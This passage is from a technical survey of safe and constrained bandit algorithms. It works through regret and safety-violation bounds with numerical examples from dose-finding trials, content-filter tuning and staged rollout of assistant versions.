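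They solve this by using a low quantile of the plausible risks that becomes more extreme as the test goes on. In the proof for this fully Bayesian version, the safety divergence in the formula shrinks to two thirds of its value, which allows up to one and a half times as many uses of an unsafe variant. In practice they ran it with a less extreme quantile, for which nobody has proved a bound, and got lower average regret.

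A few runs of the unproven version were far worse than its average. In 500 simulated tests of 50,000 exposures, where every wrong choice added 0.1 to the regret, one run reached a regret of about 2,100, or some 21,000 exposures to the wrong variants. The main term of the basic bound is about 1,100. The version with the proof had no such outliers, so an operator who runs only one test has good reason to prefer it.

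### The arthritis drug

The trial data introduced earlier cover five doses. Chen and colleagues set the infection limit at 21% for their main simulations. The last column of the table gives each dose's share of the main term in the regret bound.

| Dose | Responded | Infections | Gap that counts | Share of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 mg | 36.0% | 16.0% | 0.109 (benefit) | 4.5·ln T |
| 25 mg | 34.0% | 25.9% | 0.129 (benefit) | 3.8·ln T |
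| 75 mg | 46.9% | 18.4% | none, best safe dose | 0 |
| 150 mg | 46.5% | 20.9% | 0.004 (benefit) | 125·ln T |
| 300 mg | 53.7% | 29.3% | 0.083 (risk) | 4.3·ln T |

Chen and colleagues report a total of 137·ln T, and 125 of the 137 comes from the 150 mg dose, which is almost as good as the best one. With 50,000 patients, ln T is about 10.8, so the 150 mg dose accounts for about 1,350 out of 1,480. But each use of that dose adds only 0.004 to the total, so giving it to all 50,000 patients would add 200. Capping its contribution at 200 lowers the total for all doses to about 340.

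The 200 represents patients who would have responded to 75 mg but didn't respond to 150 mg. None of it is excess harm, because the 150 mg dose is within the limit. The excess harm comes from the 25 mg and 300 mg doses, for which the main terms give about 880 unsafe exposures and about 60 more infections than the limit allows. A bound of 137·ln T greatly overstates the test's danger.

These are only the main terms. The smaller terms grow more slowly with T, but one of them contains the cube of one over the gap, which is about 16 million for a gap of 0.004. This makes the gap-dependent bound a poor guide to a test of 50,000 patients. The worst-case bound from the last section, √(28·K·T·ln T) plus 6K·ln ln T + 32, comes to about 8,800 for five doses and 50,000 patients, which is more than the harm of 6,450 from giving everybody the worst dose. The worst-case bound has the right growth rate for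 long tests, but it is too loose to help an operator plan this one.

The simulations are more informative. Averaged over 500 runs of 50,000 exposures each, regret and unsafe exposures both stayed well below the bounds' main terms. The fully Bayesian version did best, and the versions that use Thompson sampling for the benefit did better than the one that uses only confidence limits. Chen and colleagues note that the simulated outcomes suited the Bayesian methods' assumptions, so a real trial might show a smaller advantage for these methods.

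A small change in the limit has a large effect on the formula's result for the 150 mg dose. The table below shows the results for that dose over 50,000 exposures, with regret capped at the total from giving it to everyone.

| Infection limit | Gap that counts | Bound on exposures | Bound on regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 0.004 (benefit) | all 50,000 | 200 |
| 20% | 0.009 (risk) | 43,000 | 390 |
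| 19% | 0.019 (risk) | 9,500 | 180 |

The regret peaks at the 20% limit because, as in the last section, a gap causes the most regret when it takes most of the test to detect.

At 19%, the paper's appendix gives the main term for all unsafe exposures as roughly 1,500·ln T. The stated rates give a smaller coefficient of ln T. Under the basic method's formula, it is about 874 for the 150 mg dose, 33 for 300 mg and 29 for 25 mg, or 936 in total. With the two-thirds factor of the fully Bayesian version, the total is about 1,390. The appendix probably gives rounded figures for the Bayesian version, since that version's regret bound is about 38·ln T, close to the appendix's 40·ln T.

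On the lower figure, tightening the limit from 21% to 19% raises the bound on unsafe exposures from about 880 to about 10,100, and the bound on infections beyond the limit from about 60 to about 240. The doses are unchanged, but the stricter limit makes a nearly tied safe dose slightly unsafe. When Chen and colleagues simulated the 19% limit, unsafe exposures rose as expected. Regret also rose slightly, even though the main term of its bound fell, because the 150 mg dose had always contributed far less regret than the 125·ln T the bound allowed for it.

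### Methods that limit only the average

The first section's experiment included an unsafe variant that exceeded the limit by 0.1 and was as useful as the best safe one. Two methods designed for mixtures of variants used it far more often than the doubly optimistic rule did. The doubly optimistic rule used it roughly 550 times, close to the 537 uses given by the main term of the bound for those numbers. The excess harm was about 55 with that rule and at least 800 with the mixture methods.

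One of the two mixture methods was optimistic about safety, and the other was pessimistic. Both did badly, which suggests that the problem is the search for mixtures. Chen and colleagues explain that there are far more mixtures than variants, so an operator has to explore more to find the best mixture. The optimistic method used the unsafe variant more often than the pessimistic one but still had lower regret. Each unsafe exposure added 0.1 to its regret, whereas each exposure to the less useful safe variant added 0.2. An operator would therefore choose the optimistic method to minimize regret but the pessimistic one to minimize unsafe exposures.

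In a second version of the experiment, the best safe variant was less useful, so using it alone was exactly as good as an even mixture of a safe and an unsafe variant. Nothing in the mixture methods favours either plan, so which one they settled on was essentially random. The average number of unsafe exposures grew in proportion to T.

The contrast is greatest in the earlier example of a treatment that harms everyone who gets it. The best mixture injures 100 of 1,000 patients, while under the doubly optimistic rule the operator stops after about six injuries, when the treatment's L is above the 10% limit. An optimistic rule therefore causes very little harm when the danger is this clear, provided that a handful of injuries is acceptable at all.

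### Settings on a continuous scale

The log T bounds assume a fixed list of variants, each some fixed distance from the limit. But many systems have continuous settings, such as a drug dose or the strictness of a content filter. *Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits* (Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama, 2022) studies the case where benefit and risk both change linearly with the settings, at rates the operator doesn't know.

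They prove a lower bound using a single dose x between 0 and 1. The benefit is x, the risk is a·x, and the limit on risk is 1/4. The best dose is the highest within the limit, 1/(4a). Suppose a is either 0.45 or 0.55, so that the best dose is 0.56 or 0.45 respectively. An operator who gives a dose of 0.5 loses 0.06 in benefit if a is 0.45, and exceeds the limit by 0.025 if a is 0.55. As in the last section, the worst case is when the two possible values of a differ by just too little to detect before the test ends. Here that difference is about 1/√T, and the total loss is of order √T.

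In this example no two distinct options are nearly tied. A dose of 0 is far less useful than the best dose, and a dose of 1 is far over the limit. The difficulty comes from the limit, because the best dose is exactly at it and a continuous scale always has doses just above and just below it.

The doubly optimistic rule extends to this setting. The operator considers every dose that is safe under at least one plausible value of the unknown rates and picks the one with the highest plausible benefit. Chen and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, the lost benefit grows only as log² T, while the total violation of the limit grows as √T. Most of that violation consists of very small overshoots. If the operator ignores overshoots smaller than some fixed tolerance ε, the rest also grows only as log² T. If the operator has to choose from a finite list of doses, both the lost benefit and the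 total violation grow only as log² T, without any tolerance.

In a simulated problem with two settings and 10,000 exposures, a pessimistic method never exceeded the limit but lost over 7,000 in benefit. The optimistic rule lost almost no benefit but exceeded the limit by a total of about 800, an average of 0.08 per exposure, against a limit of 0.5. The paper describes this violation as nearly four times smaller than the pessimistic method's loss, but these totals differ by a factor of almost nine.

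The argument for accepting such overshoots is that limits are rarely sharp. A slightly larger drop in a liver-function score has practically the same effect on a patient, and engineers build in wide factors of safety. This argument is good for harms that vary by degree but weaker for harms that either happen or don't. If the limit on the infection rate is 20% and the actual rate is 20.9%, nine more people in every thousand are infected than the limit allows.

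### A wrong belief costs either benefit or safety

When the best plan lies at a limit, an operator can choose which of two kinds of loss to suffer but cannot avoid both. Ben Yahmed, El Ferchichi and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Multi-Armed Bandits with Minimum Aggregated Revenue Constraints* for limits that set a minimum rather than a maximum. One of their examples is a platform that recommends films from several providers and must bring each provider a minimum average revenue.

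In the proof, the operator knows everything except how much one provider earns when the platform recommends its film in one category. The provider must earn an average of 0.25 per round, so it needs 45% of the recommendations in that category if each is worth 0.55, and 56% if each is worth 0.45. Suppose the platform gives it half. If a recommendation is worth 0.55, the platform loses about 0.02 per round by wasting recommendations that a more popular film could have used. If it is worth 0.45, the provider falls short by 0.025 per round. As with the dose, the worst case is a difference between the two possible values that is too small to detect within the test. The two losses together are then at least of order √T for any method.

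Ben Yahmed and colleagues give one method for each side of the trade-off. An operator who is optimistic about what each recommendation earns gives providers too few, so the lost benefit grows as log² T and the shortfall as √T. A pessimistic operator gives them too many, which reverses the two rates. The pessimistic plan may be impossible at first, because with wide intervals no division of the recommendations is sure to satisfy every provider. The operator must then use the optimistic plan, which causes some shortfall, until there is enough data.

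The trade-off applies only when a limit affects the best plan. If every provider would earn more than its minimum anyway, the optimistic method keeps both losses to log² T. For a deployed system, enforcing a limit causes little loss if the limit is far from the risk of every useful variant, but a great deal if it is close to the risk of the most useful one.

*Replicable Constrained Bandits* adds a requirement of repeatability, which an auditor might want. If somebody repeats the test on new users with the same random seed, the operator should with high probability make the same sequence of choices. The paper's method achieves this with regret and violation both of order √T, the same growth rate as without the requirement. To make the choices repeatable, the operator keeps to one choice until the number of uses has doubled, so an unsafe choice may stay in use for that whole stretch.

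### Agents that take several steps

So far each exposure has been a single event. A robot or software agent takes a series of actions, and a harmless action can lead to a situation where every option is harmful. Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, analyse this case with a constrained Markov decision process, a model in which each action has a benefit and a level of harm and moves the agent, partly by chance, to a new state. The limit applies to the average harm at each step separately, so a step below the limit doesn't make up for one above it.

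In this model an action is safe only if its own average cost is within the limit and every state it can lead to has at least one safe action. The operator has to work backwards from the last step to find the safe actions. An action can be unsafe for two reasons, and Zuo and colleagues define how hard each is to discover. If the action's own cost exceeds the limit by Γ, the difficulty is 1/Γ², as in the single-step case. If the action is unsafe only because it can lead to a dead end, a state with no safe action, the difficulty is the difficulty of recognizing the dead end divided by the probability of reaching it.

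Suppose an action leads to a dead end once in a thousand uses, and both actions available there exceed the harm limit by 0.1. Recognizing the dead end takes about 100 observations of each action, or 200 visits, so the operator needs about 200,000 uses of the original action. A trial with 10,000 uses would reach the dead end only about ten times, which is too few to recognize it. The 200 visits cause about 200 × 0.1 = 20 in excess harm. If the dead end were ten times rarer, recognizing it would take ten times as long, but the excess harm would still be about 20 because the number of visits needed would be the same. The rarity cancels out, as the baseline risk did for rare harms in the last section.

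Zuo and colleagues extend the doubly optimistic rule to this model. The operator permits an action if the lowest plausible value of its cost is within the limit and none of the states it has led to so far looks like a dead end. A state that the agent has never reached doesn't count against the action. The operator narrows the intervals for benefits when outcomes have varied little, but not the intervals for costs, because an action with a rare and severe cost shows no variation until the first bad outcome. When no action in a state looks safe, the operator uses the one with the highest estimated benefit, whatever its cost. This suits a proof about total violation, but in a live system it would be better to stop the agent if it can stop safely.

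Suppose the model has S states and A actions, and the agent carries out M tasks of H steps each. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the total violation is at most

H·√(S·A·M) + S²·A·H².

If every unsafe cost exceeds the limit by at least Γ, the first term becomes S·A·H/Γ, which grows with M only through logarithmic factors. For an agent with 100 states, 10 actions and a million tasks of 20 steps, the first term of the general bound is about 630,000 and the second is 40 million. The agent takes only 20 million steps, and each adds at most 1 to the violation, so the total could never reach the bound anyway. Real software agents have far more than 100 states.

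The second term disappears if every state offers a safe action at every step. An operator can sometimes arrange this by ensuring that the agent can always stop and hand the task to a person without causing harm. Without the second term, the bound in the example falls to about 3% of the largest possible violation, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

Discovering which actions are safe also delays the search for useful ones. Zuo and colleagues define C as the sum of the difficulties of all the unsafe actions that the agent could meet while behaving safely. They prove that for any method there are problems in which the lost benefit is at least of order √(S·A·H·min(M, C)), even if the results of safe behaviour don't vary at all. A limit that rules out the actions with unpredictable results can also make learning easier, because the remaining actions are easier to compare and less benefit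 is lost to random variation.

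## What does it take to avoid every unsafe exposure?

An operator who wants no unsafe exposures has to start from an option already known to be safe, and needs a reason why its results can be used to set an upper limit on the risk of the others. Even then, the guarantee holds only with high probability. The test also takes longer and gives up more benefit than one that allows some unsafe exposures, especially when the most useful variants are barely within the safety limit.

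### The first exposure

The company has a long record of its baseline giving harmful answers in 1% of uses. If nothing connects the baseline to a new candidate, that record puts no upper limit on the candidate's risk. The company can learn the risk only by using the candidate, so the first user bears a risk of unknown size. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, call the extreme case the "Heaven or Hell problem". One of two actions does unlimited good and the other unlimited harm, and nothing distinguishes them in advance, so no rule can do better than guessing.

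Methods that aim for zero violations therefore make two assumptions. The first is that the operator already knows of an option within the limit, called a safe seed. The second is that the options are linked, so that testing one gives information about the risk of others. For example, harm may rise steadily with the dose, risk may change only gradually between similar settings, or a few unknown numbers may determine the risk of every option. Without such a link, the operator can still mix a small enough proportion of the untested option with the seed to keep the mixture within the limit.

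### Growing a safe set

In 2015, Sui and colleagues introduced SafeOpt, a method that gradually expands the set of settings the data have shown to be safe. The operator tests settings within this set and uses the results to add neighbouring ones.

Suppose a company can adjust the strictness of a content filter and knows that loosening it by one unit adds at most 0.02 percentage points of risk. The present setting has a risk of 0.95% and the threshold is 1.05%. The company can loosen the filter by five units without any new data, because the risk can't rise by more than 0.10 points. If the true risk there is 1.00%, the company can loosen the filter by two more units once it has enough data to put the risk below 1.01%. An interval that reaches only 0.01 points above the estimate takes about 3.8 million answers. The steps get shorter and require more data as the risk approaches the threshold.

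If the company has only one setting to adjust, it can never test beyond an unsafe range. If the risk rises above 1.05% at some level of strictness and falls again further on, results from levels before that range cannot show that the levels after it are safe. The company can therefore never try a better level there, however long the test runs.

Wang, Wagenmaker and Jamieson (2021), in *Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints*, also object that SafeOpt has no stopping rule that guarantees the operator has found the best option, and that it may use exposures on options that have no chance of being the best.

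### Slack in the best action

If a few unknown weights determine both benefit and risk, the operator can use results from safe actions to bound the risk of quite different ones. Safe-LUCB, a method by Amani and colleagues, assumes such weights. The operator observes only the benefit of each action, estimates the weights from it and calculates the risk. Because the size of the weights has a known cap, some mild actions are certain to be safe whatever the weights are, and these serve as the seed.

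The method has two phases. In the first, the operator picks mild actions at random to learn the weights. In the second, the operator considers only actions that are safe under every plausible set of weights and picks the one with the highest plausible benefit.

The length of the first phase depends on what Amani and colleagues call the "safety gap", which is the safety margin of the best safe action, not the distance by which an unsafe action exceeds the limit. The best action is certain to be in the permitted set only when the uncertainty about its risk is smaller than its margin, so the length of the first phase must grow as one over the square of the margin.

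Suppose there are two adjustable settings, the risk limit is 0.5, the horizon is one million exposures, the error probability is 5%, and all the scale constants in the formula equal 1. A margin of 0.2 then requires about 74,000 exposures in the first phase. A margin of 0.1 requires 296,000, and a margin of 0.05 requires 1.2 million, which is more than the whole test.

If the operator knows the margin and it is positive, regret grows only as √T, ignoring logarithms. That rate can be misleading at realistic sizes. With a margin of 0.1, the bound allows a loss of about 590,000 in the first phase and only about 41,000 in the second, even though the √T growth comes from the second phase. The first figure is pessimistic because it assumes that every exposure in that phase causes the largest possible loss.

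If the best action is exactly at the limit, no amount of data can make the operator certain that it is safe. The operator must choose a slightly milder action, which loses about 1/√N per exposure after a first phase of N exposures. This is the same trade-off as in a test whose length is fixed in advance, so regret again grows as T^(2/3). The same bound applies if the margin is positive but unknown. Amani and colleagues suggest estimating the margin during the first phase and ending the phase once the estimate allows. This worked better in their simulations, but they did not prove a better bound. They also left open whether another method could improve on T^(2/3) when the margin is zero.

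### Blending with the baseline

Khezeli and Bitar (2020), in *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, define safety as never letting a round's expected benefit fall more than a fixed amount below the baseline's. They call this amount an "exploration budget". The operator uses it by blending the baseline with a randomly chosen alternative, as a doctor might replace a small part of a standard treatment.

In their worked example, the baseline has a benefit of 2.24 and the floor is 80% of that, or about 1.79, which leaves a budget of 0.448. An alternative could be worse than the baseline by at most 2, so it can make up at most 0.448/2, or 22.4%, of the blend. If the floor were 98% of the baseline's benefit, the alternative could make up only 2.24%. Its effect on the result would then be a tenth as large with the same noise, so the operator would need about a hundred times as many exposures to measure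 it.

As data accumulate, the operator can replace the baseline in the blend with better options that are by then known to be safe. The operator switches to the option that looks best once there is enough information and that option's lowest plausible benefit is above the floor. Khezeli and Bitar prove that regret grows at most as √T·log T. They avoid the slower T^(2/3) rate because the best option is at least as good as the baseline, which is above the floor, so the best option always exceeds the floor by at least an amount the operator knows.

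In 250 simulations where the permitted chance of ever breaking the floor was 10%, the method never broke it. A competing method that limits only the cumulative loss broke it early on, but it also lost less benefit at first.

### Mixing by lot

The company can choose at random which version of an assistant handles each request, though it can't blend two versions within one answer. Pacchiano and colleagues study a limit on the expected risk of the random mixture in each round. This limit permits some unsafe exposures, because each user still gets one version or the other.

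Before the company has any data, it has to allow for a candidate that harms everyone. If a share ρ of requests goes to the candidate, the expected risk could be as high as 0.01(1 − ρ) + ρ. To keep this within 1.05%, ρ can be at most about 0.05%, or one request in 2,000. At that rate, 10,000 exposures to the candidate would take 20 million requests. If tests before release have ruled out a risk above 5%, the company can start by sending the candidate one request in 80.

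The company can also raise the share as results come in. After 10,000 exposures with 110 harmful answers, the standard interval for the candidate's risk has an upper limit near 1.3%, which allows a share of about one in six. If the company keeps raising the share this way, collecting the 10,000 exposures takes roughly 150,000 requests instead of 20 million. Intervals that stay valid under constant checking are wider and would require more requests.

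If the candidate's true risk is 1.1%, the permitted share keeps rising towards one half, as in the earlier coin-flip example. Anyone who wants to avoid every unsafe exposure therefore has to judge each variant separately.

Liaw and Plaut note that methods with a safe fallback usually assume that the harm per round is bounded and that the fallback meets the safety threshold by a known margin, often called Slater's gap. The resulting bounds typically grow in inverse proportion to that margin. The company's baseline has a margin of 0.05 points. Raising the threshold to 1.5% would make the margin ten times as large and allow a first share of one request in 200.

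### The price of a thin margin

An optimistic rule takes longest to reject a useful variant that is slightly unsafe, and a pessimistic rule takes longest to accept one that is barely safe. The earlier sample-size formula for comparing a candidate with the threshold gives the number of exposures needed to show that the candidate is below 1.05%.

| Candidate's true risk | Safety margin | Exposures needed |
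|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.55 points | 1,300 |
| 0.9% | 0.15 points | 31,000 |
| 1.0% | 0.05 points | 310,000 |
| 1.04% | 0.01 points | 8.1 million |

All four candidates are safe, so these exposures cause no harm beyond the threshold. The loss is the benefit users miss while the company is still unsure. Suppose the 1.04% candidate gives a helpful answer in 70% of uses and the baseline in 65%. For every million requests the baseline handles in the meantime, users get 50,000 fewer helpful answers than the candidate would have given.

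Without a link between the versions, the company can collect those exposures only in tests that don't involve users or by choosing versions at random, and a random choice could expose people to an unsafe version. Avoiding every unsafe exposure is therefore much more practical for a drug dose or a filter setting than for a replacement model that the company knows nothing about.

### Finding the best option without unsafe exposures

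Some operators care more about making the right choice at the end of a test than about benefit during it. Wang and colleagues consider a trial of several drugs, each with a low dose known to be safe. The aim is to find the drug that does the most good at its own highest safe dose, without ever giving anyone an unsafe dose.

They first assume that benefit and toxicity rise in proportion to the dose. Suppose a drug's toxicity equals its dose, the toxicity limit is 1 and the starting dose is 0.1. The researchers begin by measuring toxicity at the starting dose to within 0.5, which is an error of 5 per unit of dose. Even if their estimate is exactly right, the measurement allows for a toxicity as high as 6 per unit, so the next dose can be 1/6, or about 0.17. Each further stage halves the measurement error, which takes about four times as many patients. If the estimates remain exactly right,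 the following doses are 0.40, 0.76 and 0.92.

The researchers drop a drug as soon as the most it could achieve at a safe dose is less than what another drug is sure to achieve, so they often don't need to find the dropped drug's exact limit.

Wang and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of patients. If Δ is the difference between the best drug and another at their highest safe doses, comparing the two takes at least a multiple of

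(1 + s*² + s²) / Δ²

patients, where s* and s are the two drugs' benefits per unit of toxicity. The 1 is the usual cost of comparing two options, and the other terms are the cost of finding out where the safe doses end. If both ratios are 1, the bound is three times the usual one.

This lower bound holds even for researchers who may use any safe dose from the start. When every drug becomes unsafe at a high enough dose, the gradual method matches the bound apart from constants and smaller terms, so in a long trial, increasing doses gradually adds little to the total. In a short trial, the smaller terms can still be very large. One of them is one over the eighth power of the toxicity limit, which is 100 million for a limit of 0.1. If the highest available dose of a drug is safe by only a small margin, the bound gains a term that grows as one over the square of that margin.

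*Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints* reports that, in simulations with 3 to 20 drugs, a more general version of the method needed about half as many drug evaluations as SafeOpt. Neither method gave an unsafe dose, and both always found the best drug. SafeOpt has no stopping rule, so Wang and colleagues had to supply one, and the factor of two partly depends on their choice. The simulated drugs are also unrealistic, because the toxicity formula gives 50% at a dose of zero, so only negative doses can meet the 30% limit. The best drug's advantage is about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the simulations provide little evidence about near ties.

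*Price of Safety in Linear Best Arm Identification* (Shang, Barlier and colleagues, 2023) shows more clearly what safety requires. Its example is a telecommunications company that wants to find the best power settings for its base stations while maintaining a minimum quality of service. The company can use each option at partial strength and knows a low strength at which all of them are safe. It tests the options at that strength for a fixed period, then works out the highest strength at which each is almost certainly safe and continues the comparison at those strengths.

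Their experiment had four options, and the best two each had a benefit of about 2 and differed by about 0.01. The quickest way to tell these two apart was to test a third option, which was unsafe above half strength. Averaged over ten runs, an ordinary method stopped after 1,915 samples, 93.5% of which were unsafe. The safe version took no unsafe samples but needed 4,254 in total, 2.2 times as many. At half strength, the third option has half the effect but the same noise, so each sample provides a quarter of the information. Avoiding every unsafe exposure is likely to take many more samples whenever the most informative option is also unsafe.

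Caution also reduces the benefit after the test. If the operator's estimate of the highest safe strength is 10% too low, the chosen option delivers 10% less benefit than it safely could.

### Harm that cannot be undone

Adding up harm over a test makes sense if good results later can make up for a bad result now. A self-driving car can't make up for a fatal crash by driving well afterwards. Liaw and Plaut model this by capping the benefit of a single action at 1 and leaving its harm unlimited. For each input, the system either follows an existing policy or abstains, and abstaining always scores 0. The policy works well on familiar inputs, and its score changes at a rate of at most L as inputs become less familiar.

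They prove two impossibility results. The first concerns systems that always act on the first input, as many bandit methods do when they try every arm once. Such a system can have an infinite expected loss from that one action if very unfamiliar inputs are common enough that the average distance from familiar inputs is infinite.

The second result shows that caution can also fail. Suppose all T inputs are at distance T from anything familiar. In one possible world, acting scores 1 every time, so a system that never acts loses T. In another, acting scores 1 − LT, so a system that acts even once loses LT − 1. The system has no information about which world it is in until it acts. Either way, the loss can grow in proportion to T, so no method can guarantee that the average loss per input will shrink towards zero.

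Their remedy is to learn only on inputs that are not too unfamiliar. The system trusts only the region within a distance of ln T, where T is the number of inputs, and always abstains outside it. It divides this region into small cells and follows an optimistic rule, acting in each cell until the data show that acting there is harmful. For a million inputs, ln T is about 14, so one mistake inside the region does at most roughly 14L of harm. The method limits the size of each mistake but doesn't rule mistakes out.

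If the system knows L in advance, regret grows more slowly than T for any fixed distribution of inputs, though often only slightly more slowly. Ignoring logarithms and the losses from abstaining on unfamiliar inputs, it grows as T^(2/3) if a single number describes each input, and as T^(11/12) if ten numbers do. For a million inputs, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and T^(11/12) is about 316,000.

The model also assumes that abstaining is harmless. That is reasonable for an assistant that declines to answer a routine question, but not for a surgical robot that stops mid-operation. The system could instead ask a person for help, but Liaw and Plaut consider this impractical for large numbers of deployed systems.

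### Average harm and actual harm

Most of these guarantees limit a variant's average harm. In *Safety by Design*, Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026) argue that this is not enough when the choice of action also affects how much outcomes vary. A higher dose, for example, may raise average toxicity and make each patient's reaction less predictable. They therefore require the harm that actually occurs to stay below a threshold τ in each round with probability at least 1 − δ.

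In their model, a dose multiplies both the average harm c and the random variation around it by a factor g between 0 and 1. A limit on the average requires g·c ≤ τ. Their limit is met if

g · ( c + κ√(2·ln(1/δ)) ) ≤ τ,

where κ measures the variation.

Suppose c is 1, κ is 0.5 and τ is 0.8. The limit on the average allows g = 0.8, but if the variation is symmetric, half the patients at that dose will exceed the threshold. With δ at 5%, the stricter formula allows only g = 0.36. This is often more cautious than necessary because the formula has to cover many kinds of variation. If the variation follows a bell curve, for example, fewer than 1% of patients exceed the threshold at g = 0.36.

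A 5% chance of a violation in each round still permits 50,000 violations in a million rounds. Limiting the chance of any violation in the whole test to 5% would require a δ of 0.000005%, which would lower g to about 0.2. Even this dose is safe only if the assumptions about c and κ are right.

The method does not need a separately known safe dose, because a dose of zero does nothing, and known caps on harm and variation make a range of low doses safe as well. Its regret grows as √T, but that regret is measured against the best dose under the stricter limit. Dragazis and Pacchiano report that in experiments it produced substantially fewer violations than methods that limit average harm.

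The two kinds of limit are equivalent when a harm either happens or doesn't. An answer from the company's assistant counts as 0 or 1, so keeping actual harm below a threshold such as 0.5 with probability at least 98.95% means keeping the risk of a harmful answer at or below 1.05%. The stricter limit matters when harms differ in severity, for instance if a few harmful answers are far worse than the rest.

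### When strict safety hides the better variant

A strict limit can prevent an operator from ever finding a better variant. This is the argument for soft limits, which an operator may exceed but incurs a penalty for doing so. The content filter with an unsafe stretch in the middle is one example of the problem. Khezeli and Bitar's method is another, because it can explore only if the floor is below the baseline's performance. If a company insists on a risk no higher than the baseline's 1%, it can't give the candidate to even one user without other information.

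Wang and colleagues run into the problem when they stop assuming that benefit and toxicity rise in proportion to the dose. They assume only that neither falls as the dose rises and that toxicity rises gradually. A drug that does little at every tested dose might then become very effective just below the limit. To rule this out, the researchers have to test a dose at or slightly above the limit, so Wang and colleagues allow a small overshoot. The number of patients needed includes a term proportional to one over the square of the permitted overshoot, so making the overshoot ten times smaller can require up to a hundred times as many patients.

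Whether an overshoot is worth allowing depends on how serious the harm is. Finding out that the 1.1% candidate is unsafe causes about 170 harmful answers beyond the threshold, as calculated earlier. Refusing to test a safe candidate that is helpful five percentage points more often loses 50,000 helpful answers per million requests. If the two candidates are equally likely and look the same before testing, refusing to test either is justified only if a harmful answer is several hundred times as bad as an unhelpful one. That ratio is implausible for a rude or misleading answer but quite plausible for one that leads to someone's death.

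## What does a loss limit set against the current system guarantee?

An operator can limit the total loss from a test instead of the risk of each exposure. The limit usually requires that, at every moment, the test has delivered at least a fixed fraction of the benefit the current system would have delivered by then. Several methods keep to such a limit with high probability, though they require using the current system more often. But an operator can stay within the limit while using a slightly worse variant indefinitely, and a limit expressed as a percentage of successes allows far too much of a rare harm.

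### A running budget

Wu and colleagues call this problem the conservative bandit. Their example is a fictional company that wants to try new content on its website but needs cash, so at no point can it afford to have lost more than 10% of its usual revenue. In this section, α is the allowed fraction of loss, not the threshold on risk. If the baseline's average benefit is μ₀, the limit is

total expected benefit after t exposures ≥ (1 − α) · μ₀ · t

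for every t up to the horizon. The budget is the left side minus the right side, and it must never fall below zero.

In the paper's simulations, the baseline has a mean benefit of 0.5, one variant has 0.6 and three have 0.4. With α at 0.1, the limit requires 0.45 per exposure. Each use of the baseline adds 0.05 to the budget, each use of the 0.6 variant adds 0.15, and each use of a 0.4 variant subtracts 0.05. An operator who knew these means could offset each use of a 0.4 variant with one use of the baseline.

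In practice the operator doesn't know them and has to work with a cautious estimate of the budget. In the paper's method, Conservative UCB (for "upper confidence bound"), the operator takes four steps before each exposure:

1. For each alternative, compute the highest and lowest average benefit consistent with its record.
2. Propose the variant with the highest plausible benefit.
3. Compute the lowest plausible budget after using the proposed variant. To do this, value every past use, and the proposed one, at that variant's lowest plausible benefit.
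4. If the result is zero or more, use the proposed variant. Otherwise use the baseline, which adds αμ₀ to the budget.

Testing starts slowly because an untried variant could have no benefit. Trying it could therefore take 0.45 from the budget, which takes nine uses of the baseline to build up. Each later trial could take the same amount until the variant's lower limit rises above zero. The simpler of the paper's two formulas sets the limits √(2·ln(Kn³/δ)/n) above and below the observed average, where n is the number of uses, K the number of alternatives and δ the permitted chance of error. With four alternatives and a δ of 1 in 10,000, the 0.6 variant typically needs about 140 uses before its lower limit rises above zero, and about 3,100 before it passes 0.45. Until then, under the cautious estimate, each use of the best variant reduces the budget. The paper's other formula gives narrower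 intervals, which shortens the wait.

With probability at least 1 − δ, Conservative UCB keeps the expected total above the limit at every exposure. The actual total can still fall below it by chance. Because the limit applies to a total, it allows the "banking" described in the first section. After 100,000 uses of the 0.6 variant, the budget is 15,000, and the limit would then permit about 33,000 consecutive uses of a variant with no benefit.

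### What the limit costs

The worst-case bound on the regret of Conservative UCB is of order

√(K·T·L) + K·L / (α·μ₀),

where L = 2·ln(KT³/δ). The first term is the ordinary cost of learning, which an operator without a limit also pays. The second is the price of the limit.

The second term comes from the uses of the baseline. Exploring an alternative can lower the cautious budget by at most about 6L divided by either the alternative's distance below the best variant or its lead over the baseline, whichever is larger. Each use of the baseline restores αμ₀, so dividing that drop by αμ₀ gives the number of baseline uses needed. Each of those uses loses the difference between the baseline and the best variant.

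For the simulated case with 10,000 exposures, the detailed version of the bound allows a loss of about 4,600 from learning and 23,000 from the limit. Giving everyone the baseline would lose only 1,000, and the bound doesn't fall below the loss from doing that until the test reaches about 400,000 exposures. The bound is more useful for showing how the loss from the limit changes. Halving α doubles that loss, while lengthening the test raises it only logarithmically. If the operator also has to estimate the baseline's benefit, the 6 in the bound becomes a 7.

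Under the alternative that Wu and colleagues call BudgetFirst, the operator uses only the baseline until the budget covers the largest loss R that an ordinary bandit method could cause over the whole test, and then runs that method. Building that budget takes about R/(αμ₀) exposures, or 20R in the simulated case. R grows as √T, so the limit multiplies the ordinary regret instead of adding to it. With the unknown constant in R set to 1, R is about 680 for a test of 10,000 exposures. Building the budget would then take about 13,500 exposures, so the test would end before the operator had tried anything but the baseline.

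When α is small, no method can avoid a shortfall of order K/(αμ₀), because alternatives may be nearly tied with the baseline. Over T exposures, the limit allows a total loss of αμ₀T. Suppose each of K alternatives is worse than the baseline by d, but the operator has to check whether one of them is better by d. By the argument in the paper's proof, this takes at least 1/(4d²) uses of each alternative, for a total loss of at least K/(4d). If d is below K/(4αμ₀T), that loss exceeds the limit, so the operator can't find out. If one alternative is better, the operator may then miss a benefit of up to dT, which can be as much as K/(4αμ₀).

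The extra loss from the limit depends on K, α and μ₀ in the same way in the upper and lower bounds, apart from a logarithm, but its size is very uncertain. In the simulated case, the term for the limit is about 1.6 in the lower bound and 23,000 in the upper bound. The lower bound's term for ordinary learning is 28, so by that bound the limit matters only if α is below about 0.6%.

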